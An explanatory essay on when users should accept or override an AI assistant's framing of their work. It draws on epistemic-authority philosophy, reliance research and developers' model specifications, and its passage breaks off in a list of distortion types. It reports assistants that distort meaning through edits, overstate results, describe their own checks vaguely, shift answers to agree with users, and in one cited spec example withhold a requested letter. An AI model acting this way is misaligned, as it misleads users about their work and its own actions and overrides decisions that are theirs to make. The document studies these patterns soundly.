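# When to accept an AI assistant's framing of your work and when to take the lead

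## What does it mean to defer to an assistant's framing?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft letters, revise reports, write code and search the research literature. The reply usually contains more than the user requested. When an assistant edits a report, for example, its wording or a closing note also conveys what the report's main point is, how strong the evidence is and whether the job is complete. Such a description is a framing. It defines what the problem is, what counts as success and what matters most in a piece of work. To defer to a framing is to accept it because of who or what gave it, without deciding the matter yourself.

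People regularly defer to doctors, accountants, and colleagues who know the file better, often with good reason. Deferring to an AI assistant's framing is awkward because the framing tends to come mixed in with help that the user did want.

### Framing, answers and wording

Donald Schön watched architects, engineers and psychotherapists at work, and argued in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) that professional training concentrates on problem solving, or choosing the means to a known end. Practitioners first have to do what he called problem setting, which means deciding which features of a confused situation to attend to and what end to pursue. For example, engineers can't decide which road to build by applying the techniques they use to build it.

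In research on news and politics, Entman's *Framing* (1993) defined framing as selection and salience. A communicator picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. In Entman's account, frames can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, and what they leave out may matter as much as what they include. His best-known illustration comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When told that 200 people would be saved under one programme, 72% chose it, but only 22% chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die.

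An assistant's framing can therefore suggest a different conclusion from its answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions, all taken from papers newly accepted at a conference. When it had to choose yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In most of the others, it conceded that the question was open but described earlier work as having covered most of it. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, answered one question with "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", but its separate verdict on the same evidence was no, and it put the chance of prior study at 30%.

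Zyskind then gave the answers to other AI models and asked whether to pursue each project. When an answer did not plainly call the question open, these simulated readers recommended explaining what was new 84% of the time, compared with 23% when it did. They almost never recommended dropping the project. Human researchers might react differently, but the experiment shows that a model can reach the right judgement and still describe the work in a way that makes it look less new than it is.

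Framing also differs from wording, though this line is harder to see. Wording is whatever an editor can change without altering the claims or their emphasis. Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, illustrates the difference with an invented study of people who took part in a programme. Because the study did not assign them at random, its author may write that contact with the programme "is associated with" a better outcome, but not that the programme produces one. An editor who swaps one verb for the other has changed the argument, even if the sentence reads better. Rudkin proposes that authors record in advance which claims they authorise, which they prohibit and which qualifications must stay. An editor may still cut words for brevity, but not if they are a required qualification. Rudkin has not tested whether the scheme improves manuscripts, but it gives authors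 who worry about "changing the meaning" something specific to check line by line.

An AI assistant can change the meaning of a text even when asked only for light editing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three small models from 2025 a set of 86 student essays on self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and removed "perhaps". This reversed the student's reason and made the conclusion more certain.

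### The charity report

Suppose a charity worker has written a report on one of her charity's programmes. Attendance rose from 40 to 52 after the programme began, but there was no comparison group of similar people who went without it. She asks an assistant to tighten the report. The assistant makes the prose clearer, changes "attendance rose" to "the programme works", and says it has checked the figures.

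The shorter sentences and cleaner grammar are changes in wording, but "The programme works" changes the framing in three ways. First, it shifts from the past tense to the present. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), which tested summaries from ten models, explains that a result in the past tense refers to a particular sample, while the same result in the present tense conveys something broader. The worker's sentence was about 52 people in one period, and the new one is about the programme in general. Second, it implies that the programme caused the rise in attendance. Attendance might have risen because the season changed or a similar service nearby closed, and without a comparison group the figures can't rule out either. Third, it treats attendance as success, though a programme can fill a room and still fail at what the charity set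 it up to do. In Entman's terms, the phrase diagnoses a cause and makes a judgement, and a funder would easily infer a remedy too, which is to keep funding the programme.

General statements in the present tense can make a complicated finding easier to understand, and if the charity had good evidence from several well-designed trials, "the programme works" might be the better sentence. The problem is that the charity's evidence doesn't support such a general claim.

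An assistant can also weaken a claim. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers under different instructions. When asked only to polish, the six models in this comparison softened between 3% and 11% of the claims and retracted almost none. When asked to address the concerns a reviewer might raise, GPT-6 Astra softened 33% and retracted about 10%. Two doctoral students checked 58 claims in its rewrites against the full papers and agreed that the model had altered 48 of them. Of those 48 changes, both students thought 28 were warranted and 10 were unnecessary.

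So the assistant's edits depend partly on what the charity worker asks for. A current model may well leave "attendance rose" alone if she only asks it to tighten her prose, but may add so many disclaimers that the rise is hard to notice if she asks it to prepare the report for a sceptical funder. Either way, the assistant would be going beyond editing and deciding how much her evidence supports.

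### The user's work and the assistant's work

The claim that "the programme works" describes the user's own work: what the draft argues, what its numbers mean and how important the result is. The note about the figures instead describes what the assistant did, checked and finished.

"Checked the figures" could mean that the assistant compared 40 and 52 with the attendance register, confirmed the subtraction, or looked at whether the same two numbers appear wherever the report mentions attendance. All three are checks, but only the comparison with the register tests whether 40 and 52 are the true counts. By choosing the word "checked", the assistant has settled what counts as checking, just as "works" settles what counts as success.

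The user can compare "the programme works" with her original sentence and with what she knows of the programme, but she can't tell from the finished page what the assistant's check consisted of. To find out, she needs a record of the process, such as the files the assistant opened or the calculation it ran, or she has to repeat the check.

Accepting one kind of framing can also make the other easier to accept. A reader who learns that the figures are sound may be more willing to believe the claim that rests on them. But if the assistant did compare both numbers with the register and found them correct, that would establish only that attendance rose from 40 to 52, which the worker had already written, and not whether the programme caused the rise.

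### Terms for reliance

Researchers who study how people use machine advice have terms for the ways a worker can respond to it. The terms overlap because some describe the worker's choice and others describe how well that choice turned out.

| Term | Meaning | In the charity report |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Accepting another's judgement because of who or what gave it, without settling the matter oneself | The worker keeps "the programme works" because the assistant usually knows how to put things |
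| Override | Rejecting or replacing what the assistant proposed | She puts "attendance rose" back |
| Taking the lead | Setting the framing oneself and using the assistant within it | She instructs the assistant beforehand to report the rise and claim nothing about its cause |
| Delegation | Deciding to let the assistant act before seeing what it will produce | She has the assistant tighten the report and send it to the trustees unread |
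| Adoption | Deciding whether to use an assistant's output after seeing it | She reads the new version and decides whether to paste it in |
| Over-reliance | Accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuitable | She sends a funder the claim that the programme works |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting AI output that is right and would have helped | Annoyed by one phrase, she throws away the whole edit and keeps her clumsy draft |
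| Appropriate reliance | Accepting good AI output and rejecting bad, because one can tell them apart | She keeps the shorter sentences and refuses "works", because she sees that the figures cannot show a cause |

Accepting an assistant's framing is not always deferring to it. If the worker reads "the programme works", thinks about the evidence and agrees, she has made her own judgement, in this case a poor one. An observer who sees only the final report cannot tell this apart from deference. Large studies face the same difficulty. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people to edit AI-written paragraphs until these matched their political opinions. The writers changed the text only 23% of the time, which looks like widespread deference. But they also preferred the AI version to their own paragraph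 in 63% of cases, and in about half of those the reason they gave was that it expressed their opinion better. Presumably some deferred and some agreed, and some may have changed their views without noticing.

Delegation and adoption require different knowledge. When the worker delegates, the output doesn't exist yet, so she can rely only on the assistant's record and her sense of the task. When she decides whether to adopt a finished text, she can inspect it, but she has to avoid accepting it just because it reads well. An error can also do more harm under delegation, since the trustees may have read the report before she does.

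Appropriate reliance is the hardest of these to observe. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Ten counted reliance as appropriate when a person followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. By this simple standard, someone who accepts everything scores well whenever the AI is usually correct. Another ten used a stricter approach from Schemmer and colleagues, which looks at cases where the person's initial decision conflicts with the advice. A person shows discernment by abandoning an incorrect decision for correct advice or by keeping a correct decision against incorrect advice. When the person and the AI were both correct from the start, we can't tell from the final answer whether the person could have spotted a mistake.

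The stricter standard is the one that matters for the charity worker. If she accepts the whole edit unread, the grammar will be right and the figures may be too, but that won't show she can tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

The standard is also hard to apply to her case, because these experiments score people against a correct answer and a framing may not have one. Anyone with the figures can see that "The programme works" goes beyond the evidence. But suppose the assistant had instead opened with a volunteer's story and moved attendance to the last page. Every sentence could be true and the report could still be wrong for its purpose, so over-reliance has to include accepting unsuitable suggestions as well as false ones.

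### Deferring by degrees and in parts

Between doing everything oneself and handing everything over there are many intermediate arrangements. Engineers have graded them for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. For AI agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the role left to the user:

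- An operator directs every action, as when the worker dictates each change to the report.
- A collaborator plans and edits alongside the agent and can take over at any point.
- A consultant lets the agent lead and supplies expertise and preferences when it asks for them.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, meets a risk or needs consent, for instance before it sends the report.
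- An observer can watch the activity log and switch the agent off, but has no other part in the work.

These roles describe control over actions, which does not always bring control over framing. A worker who approves each step without reading it has deferred about as fully as an observer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists such meaningless approvals as an unsolved design problem. Conversely, a worker who decides in advance what the report may claim can hand over nearly all the writing and still be taking the lead. And an operator who dictates every word may already have taken her idea of what the report shows from the assistant.

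People can also defer to an assistant on one part of a job and refuse to on another. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents. In some rounds an agent could answer for the team, losing points if it answered too early and got it wrong, and the players could mute it. In discussion rounds the players gave their own answer first, then saw the agents' suggestions with explanations and made the final decision. One agent heard the opening of a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ. Its team immediately asked to mute it. Muting applied only to the rounds where agents could answer unprompted, so the players would still see its suggestions in later discussion rounds and could weigh them before answering.

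The charity worker can divide her report in the same way. She might accept the assistant's commas without checking them, compare the attendance figures with the register herself, and write the sentence about what the programme achieved before asking for help with the rest.

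## If the assistant is usually right, when is it rational to override it?

When the charity worker changes "the programme works" back to "attendance rose", she overrides an assistant trained on far more writing about programme evaluation than she will ever read. If it is usually right, she needs a reason to think this case is an exception. Philosophers have debated the same problem about trusting doctors, scientists and priests. They call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed than that person to find the truth about a subject. They disagree about what the person should then do with her own reasons.

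### Letting the authority's judgement replace one's own

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority's directives replace reasons people would otherwise act on. Linda Zagzebski later extended this idea from action to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it, and that this reason replaces one's other reasons on the question. This replacement, called preemption, doesn't require anyone to forget what they know. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, repeats Zagzebski's comparison with a red light. A driver who stops because the law requires it still knows that he is in a hurry, but he doesn't weigh his hurry against the law. The authority doesn't have to be a person. Zagzebski includes satellite navigation, and Baril's review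 of her book *Epistemic Authority* notes that she also includes thermometers.

Keren sets out the main argument for preemption, the track-record argument, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. Raz imagines someone deciding whether to sell some shares. All he knows about his financial adviser is that she gets such decisions right more often than he does. He could make up his own mind first and then give her opinion extra weight wherever they differ. He would do as well as she does when her opinion prevailed, but whenever he stuck with his own, he would be relying on the worse judge, so he can match her record only by following her every time.

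Suppose an assistant answers 90% of two-choice questions correctly and a user answers 60% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the user is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the assistant is. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 54, only the assistant is right on 36, only the user is right on 6, and both are wrong on 4. If the user always follows the assistant, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer on a third of their 42 disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80. Her 60% record overstates how well she does when she overrides the assistant, because she is right in only one of every seven disagreements.

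Preemptionists add that people who mix in their own judgement tend to lose accuracy. Lackey describes experiments, cited by Zagzebski, in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People asked to predict the next flash say green only about 75% of the time, and are right about 63% of the time.

But the people watching the light knew nothing that could have told them when to guess red. In the shares example, Raz likewise assumed that the person had no other relevant information. So his argument is a reason not to override a better source on a hunch or out of a general sense of one's own competence. It doesn't cover cases where one has a specific reason to think the source is wrong this time.

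Keren accepts preemption but thinks the argument fails for belief. The investor must either sell or keep his shares, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the user in the example suspends judgement on all 42 disagreements, she forms beliefs only on the other 58 questions and is right on 54 of them, or 93%. She has 4 false beliefs instead of 10, but she gives up 36 true ones. That is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than six times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replied that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that the user should follow it when it does. She granted that someone who hates error more than they love truth may reasonably suspend judgement more often.

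Keren also points out that a source can be more reliable than you and still be unreliable. A student who is nearly always wrong about a subject has no good reason to believe a classmate who is wrong slightly less often.

### Weighing it with everything else

On the total-evidence view, a person weighs the authority's judgement together with her own reasons. Lackey argues for this partly because preemption would leave people unable to reject outrageous claims. Suppose a churchgoer accepts her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her evidence, she has no grounds left for rejecting the claim. Grundmann replies in *Preemptive Authority* (2021) that laypeople can't dismiss an expert's claim merely because it sounds outrageous, since some true claims sound outrageous too, but that they often have other grounds for doing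 so. Jäger gives examples in the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* (2022): other authorities disagree, the expert has made a logical mistake, or the claim has false implications for another field. He adds that people in a thoroughly corrupt community may have none of these grounds.

Another of Jäger's objections, that an authority may not know everything the layperson knows, applies more often to AI assistants. He retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed. He may have been right to obey, but that depends partly on whether the instructor had already considered whatever led Bocheński to 9,500 feet.

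Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?*, builds this condition into the definition of an authority. If a botanist leading a hike says that the purple flowers are Bavarian gentians, you should believe her, unless you have secretly spray-painted them purple. On Dormandy's account, a hiker who had already read about gentians may be more confident than one who has only the botanist's word, and can keep much of that confidence if the botanist turns out to be a fraud. But reasons against the botanist's view lose all their force, because a real authority has presumably considered them and reached her conclusion anyway. If such a reason keeps some force, Dormandy concludes that the source is not an authority on that question but more like a PhD supervisor, whose opinion the student should move towards without simply adopting it.

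Some preemptionists have also narrowed their claim. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a version that Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann proposed. In this version, an expert's opinion cancels a layperson's evidence from that field unless the layperson has reason to think the expert ignored that evidence. Lackey had suggested following experts except when one is sure they are wrong. Hexsel answers that laypeople are often sure of false things, and that their certainty often comes from not knowing the field.

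The two sides now agree on a good deal in practice. Both allow a person to use evidence that the authority has missed, and Jäger notes that some critics of preemption accept preemption when the layperson is clueless and the authority is highly reliable. They still disagree about whether a layperson may give weight to a reason that the authority has considered and rejected. Hexsel would give it none, while Lackey would let the layperson keep counting it.

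### Lange's conditions for AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to AI. He sees the appeal of preemption, since some systems outperform human experts in narrow domains and never get tired. But he thinks the usual objections to it are stronger for AI. A system with an impressive record can look infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered what they know. He also argues that AI gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a question is beyond a human expert's competence. That seems truer of a program that labels X-rays than of a chat assistant, which can express doubt and will give reasons when asked, though those reasons may not be what produced its answer.

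Lange's own proposal is a total-evidence view with deference as the default. The user defers to a system that has earned the status of an authority, but withholds or reconsiders when any of four conditions holds:

- **The question falls outside the system's validated domain.** Tests of how well an assistant edits prose reveal little about how well it judges whether a charity's programme succeeded.
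- **There are signs of bias or recurring error.** The worker may have noticed that the assistant regularly turns "rose after" into "rose because of".
- **A comparably reliable source disagrees.** This might be an evaluation specialist or another AI system.
- **The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.** She knows that a similar service nearby closed in the month attendance rose, and she never mentioned it.

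The last condition will often hold when someone asks a general-purpose assistant about her own work, because the assistant has only what she has typed or attached. Lange suggests that users can give the system the missing reason and ask it to reassess. This is often the easiest option, although an assistant may also change its answer just to agree with the user.

Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify as authorities. He asks for sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions holds. Narrow medical-imaging tools come close after rigorous clinical validation. A more capable assistant doesn't automatically meet this standard, because the standard also depends on what people have tested. An assistant may write excellent reports even though nobody has measured how often it is right about small charities.

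*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) takes the more radical position that no AI system is an expert, however accurate its predictions, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. A person and an AI system can together form a hybrid that counts as an expert and an authority, but only if the person has successfully made the system part of her own thinking. If this is right, users have no obligation to defer to the AI system by itself. They may still have good reason to use its answers, just as they use readings from a thermometer, which understands nothing. The objection matters more for framings, since deciding what is most important in a report seems to require some understanding of it.

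### How strong the contrary evidence must be

Lange's conditions cover when a user should think again, but not how much evidence would justify an override. In the earlier example, where a question has two possible answers and the 90% assistant disagrees with the 60% user, the odds are 36 to 6, or six to one, that the assistant is right. By Bayes's rule, the user should divide those odds by how many times likelier her evidence would be if the assistant were wrong than if it were right. Evidence six times likelier makes the two answers equally probable, so she needs at least that much before she overrides. If her evidence is ten times likelier, the odds become ten to six in her favour, and she has a 62.5% chance of being right.

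Suppose the assistant says that the charity counted attendance the same way before and after the programme began, and the worker thinks it didn't. Suppose also that the assistant is right in six out of seven such disagreements. The worker then finds a colleague's note that appears to describe a change in the counting. She would expect to find such a note in half the cases where the assistant is wrong and in one in twenty where it is right, so the note is ten times as likely if the assistant is wrong. She should override the assistant, but she will still be mistaken in three out of eight such cases.

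The evidence also has to be new. Her initial opinion can't count again as a reason to override, because the calculation already includes her 60% record, which measures how often such opinions are right. If she had attached the note to her request, it might not be new either, since the assistant may have taken it into account.

A user's confidence can count as evidence if she has a record of how often she is right when she feels sure. Suppose that figure is 95%, and the assistant is still right 90% of the time on those questions. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 in her favour, and she should override it without further evidence. This partly settles the dispute between Lackey and Hexsel. Feeling sure is a good reason to override the assistant for people whose certainty has proved reliable, but few users will have kept the records to find out.

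The required evidence falls quickly as the two accuracies get closer. It equals the assistant's odds of being right divided by the user's. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the user 60%, their odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the required ratio is 9 divided by 1.5, or 6.

| Assistant right | User right | How often they disagree | Assistant right when they disagree | Evidence that makes the answers equally likely |
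|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 40% | 98.5% | 66 times likelier if the assistant is wrong |
| 90% | 60% | 42% | 86% | 6 times |
| 90% | 80% | 26% | 69% | 2.25 times |
| 80% | 78% | 33% | 53% | 1.13 times |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 50% | None: already equally likely |

Jäger uses 80% and 78% as an example of accuracies too close for one party to be the other's authority. With a gap that small, almost any relevant evidence would be enough to override the more accurate party. Dormandy considers 70% against 60%, where the better source is right in about 61% of disagreements. She suggests that someone averse to error may do best to believe neither answer. The accuracies being compared must be for the kind of question at hand. A worker who is right 60% of the time about statistics may be right 95% of the time about what happened at her own centre last March.

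The assumption that the user and the assistant err independently is often false. If the user learned the subject from the same assistant, she will probably share some of its mistakes. Suppose both are wrong on 7 questions in 100 instead of 4, while their overall accuracies stay the same. They now disagree on 36 questions and the assistant is right on 33 of them, so to override it she needs evidence that is eleven times more likely if the assistant is wrong than if it is right. If a second source is also right 90% of the time, errs independently of both, and gives the same answer as the user, it cancels the assistant's advantage and leaves her with the 60% chance of being right that she started with. A second AI model may not be independent, because it may have learned the same mistakes.

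### Why track records are weaker evidence for framings

All of these calculations depend on accuracy rates, which can be measured only if someone can eventually check the answers. Many framings can't be checked this way. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who observes that experts are easiest to identify when there is an "independent check" on who is getting things right, and that moral expertise has none. Framings such as "attendance is the main result" or "the volunteer's story should come first" largely lack one too. A funder may like the report and a trustee dislike it, but neither reaction shows which framing was correct. Hexsel defends preemption but doesn't apply it to philosophy, because he thinks most philosophers probably lack a substantial number of true beliefs about their subject.

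A good record on checkable questions doesn't show that an assistant is equally good at framing. In Zyskind's test, for example, a user who judged GPT-6 Astra only by its yes-or-no verdicts would have missed how often its ordinary answers made new research sound old.

Several framings may also be defensible at once, whereas disagreement on a two-option question means that somebody is wrong. Suppose the assistant's framing is defensible 90% of the time and the user's 60% of the time, again independently. Even if they never choose the same framing, both choices are defensible in 54 cases out of 100, and the user makes no mistake by keeping her own. Switching to the assistant's would replace an indefensible framing with a defensible one in only 36. So if the assistant frames her report differently, that is much weaker evidence against her than a contrary answer to a factual question would be.

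An assistant can still be useful without being an authority on the answer. Jäger describes a "Socratic" authority, who may not know the answer but helps others find new reasons and reassess the ones they have. For example, if the assistant asks why the report opens with attendance, the worker may realise she chose it only because it was easy to count.

Some framings do include claims that people can check. If the assistant says "the programme caused the rise", the charity could compare its attendance with that of a similar centre without the programme, or allocate places by lottery and see how those who missed out fared. Over many such cases, someone could count how often the assistant's causal claims held up. People can check "the report is complete" against the funder's list of requirements, and "reviewers will object most to the sample size" against the reviews when they arrive.

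Nobody has made such a comparison for the charity worker's programme, so she has no good basis for accepting or denying the causal claim. She can suspend judgement, as Keren recommends, by writing "attendance rose" in her report and leaving the cause open. Whether higher attendance counts as success is a separate question, which the assistant's record on factual matters can't settle.

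## Which parts of the work are the user's to decide?

Even if the assistant could establish exactly why attendance rose from 40 to 52, someone would still have to decide whether the charity wants the programme to attract more people or to help lonely people make friends.

This suggests that the user should decide the goals of the work, the values behind them and the trade-offs she will accept. The assistant may know better about facts and methods, and she may have good reason to defer to it there.

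### Ends and means

One argument for this division is that the right goal depends partly on what a person or organisation cares about, which intelligence alone doesn't supply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has objective criteria, but isn't enough to determine which trade-offs a model should make between values.

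Another argument is about who has the right to decide, and it would hold even if the assistant had better judgment. A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon correctly expects to lengthen her life, because she has to live with the result. Likewise, the worker could follow the assistant on every factual question and still choose the goal, because the charity is accountable for that choice.

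The choice may not be hers alone, though. An employee's purview, the set of matters that are their own to decide, is limited. The trustees decide what the charity is for, and the funder may have given its grant for a particular purpose. If the worker quietly redefines success as attendance, she oversteps too.

Some questions that look methodological also involve a trade-off. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

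Suppose the worker and her trustees think that wrongly telling a funder the programme caused the rise would be four times as bad as leaving out a true claim. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, making it has an expected harm of 4 × (1 − *p*), and omitting it has an expected harm of *p*. They should make the claim only if *p* is above 80%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and if the false claim were nine times as bad, it would be 90%. The assistant may be better at estimating *p*, but the charity has to decide how bad each mistake would be. An assistant that writes that the evidence is "strong enough" has estimated *p* and also made that decision for the charity.

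Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probability and let whoever has to act decide. That is good advice for an assistant when it can give a sensible estimate.

The charity report contains several kinds of question:

| Question | Who should settle it | What the assistant can contribute |
|---|---|---|
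| Did attendance rise from 40 to 52? | Anyone who compares the figures with the register | The comparison, if it has the register |
| Could ordinary variation explain the rise? | Whoever is best at the statistics, possibly the assistant | The calculation and its assumptions |
| Is the programme meant to fill the room or reduce loneliness? | The trustees | A warning that the report measures only attendance |
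| How probable must a causal claim be before the report makes it? | The worker and the trustees | An estimate of the probability |
| Should a participant's story open the report? | The worker, with the participant's consent | A prediction of how funders would react |

The participant's story shows why the division is only a rough guide. Deciding where to put it in the report involves weighing someone's privacy against a better chance of funding, even though it looks like a question of presentation.

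### Deferring about right and wrong

If some people judge moral questions better than others, why shouldn't we defer to them on ends too? Philosophers call this moral deference. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath considers people who hold a moral view only because someone else holds it. For example, a man might know all the ordinary facts about meat but believe that eating it is wrong only because a reliable friend says so. That seems odd, while trusting the friend's directions to a museum would not. McGrath calls it a puzzle because, if there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others.

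McGrath's puzzle concerns *pure* moral deference, where the person already has the relevant non-moral information. If the friend had instead described how farms treat animals, the man could rely on that description and draw his own conclusion. Most of what the charity worker might learn from an assistant about loneliness or privacy law is also non-moral information.

Alison Hills explains the oddness in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She allows that someone can learn that eating meat is wrong by being told, but thinks they would still lack moral understanding. That understanding includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. People need it to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. Hills therefore recommends treating other people's moral views as advice to think through.

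If the assistant tells the worker not to use a participant's story and she obeys without asking why, she will be no better prepared next month when someone sends her a photograph of him. If she understands that he agreed to talk to staff and not to funders, she can decide about the photograph herself.

David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that deferring to someone else's moral judgement can be right, although he accepts that a person who has to defer is missing something valuable. He imagines having to decide whether to support a war when a friend has judged earlier wars better than he has. If he insists on his own judgement, he runs a greater risk of supporting an unjust war, and its victims could complain that he put his own moral understanding ahead of their safety.

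Enoch's argument is convincing when other people bear the risk and the adviser has a better record. Few users could show that an assistant has such a record on moral questions, because the answers can rarely be checked independently. But the argument shows that "it's my decision" is a weaker reply when someone else could be harmed. If the assistant objects that the report reveals a participant's illness, the worker should pause and check, even if she disagrees at first. If it only says that friendship is a nobler aim than exercise, she and the trustees can ignore it, because a charity wrongs nobody by choosing either.

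She can also ask the assistant for its reasons. If she thinks them through and finds them persuasive, she has the understanding Hills wanted and doesn't need to defer.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want changes to its content. This guidance is meant to prevent changes like the grammar edit described earlier, in which Claude Haiku reversed a student's reason, though that model came out before this version of the document.

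Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider the purpose behind a request. If a user asks it to fix one bug in a program, it should point out others it notices, but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object, but should then try to do it the user's way. Users have a right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

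Under Anthropic's guidelines, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if they have said they want to improve their programming. This test is useful but hard for Claude to apply from one conversation, because people rarely say which skills they want to keep.

A section called "Preserving epistemic autonomy" describes two dangers in how Claude influences what people believe. The first is manipulation. Claude may be manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset them if they found out. The second is complacency and dependence. Askell and colleagues think it can be healthy to depend on a source one can't easily check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is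 reliable and that people's trust responds to how reliable it is. On political and social questions, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions to itself unless asked. More broadly, Askell and colleagues want Claude to help people see more wisely "by their own lights", even though this may sometimes conflict with simpler kinds of help.

The warning sign for manipulation would not catch many of the framings in the charity report. An assistant that changes "attendance rose" to "the programme works" might readily disclose the change, and the worker might be pleased with it.

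OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), addresses this problem more directly. It forbids the assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering. Under the spec, the assistant should follow the best evidence on factual questions, while on moral questions it should generally give context without taking a side, except on fundamental violations of human rights.

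When a request is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the nuisance of a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean the one in New York and say so. If a user asks for a Valentine's card for their husband, it should find out more first, because a generic card would be useless. For most tasks, it should make an attempt and explain what further information would help.

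The assistant should also point out briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then respect the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a user who has been saving for a home asks for a resignation letter because he plans to quit the next day. The approved reply reminds him of his savings and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. The reminder is useful, but withholding the letter seems unnecessary. The assistant could have put its concern above a finished draft, and he would still have had until the next day to reconsider.

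These rules come from the October 2025 version, and OpenAI has revised the document twice since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 version added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 version clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes list no change to the rules on steering or on respecting the user's decision.

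Both companies' documents state aims rather than actual behaviour. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs. OpenAI describes its own as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current behaviour, and explains that training can lag behind it, miss unusual cases or accidentally teach the wrong thing. OpenAI has also released tests of how well its models comply, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), and reports broad improvement over time. A user can reasonably cite these documents when telling an assistant to leave her argument alone, but she still has to check whether the edit changed it.

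### What happens when people hand over the judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for cases where using an assistant might separate people from their own values or from the facts. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. When people also labelled a sample, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs, which is a fairly forgiving standard with only four levels.

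They distinguish three kinds of distortion, and illustrate them with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

- **Reality distortion:** the assistant leads the person to believe that the forest, which has endangered species in it, is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the person knows what the forest is and cares about it, but the conversation pressures them into putting economic needs first.
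- **Action distortion:** the person still wants to protect the forest, but the public comment that the assistant drafts for them doesn't express their position.

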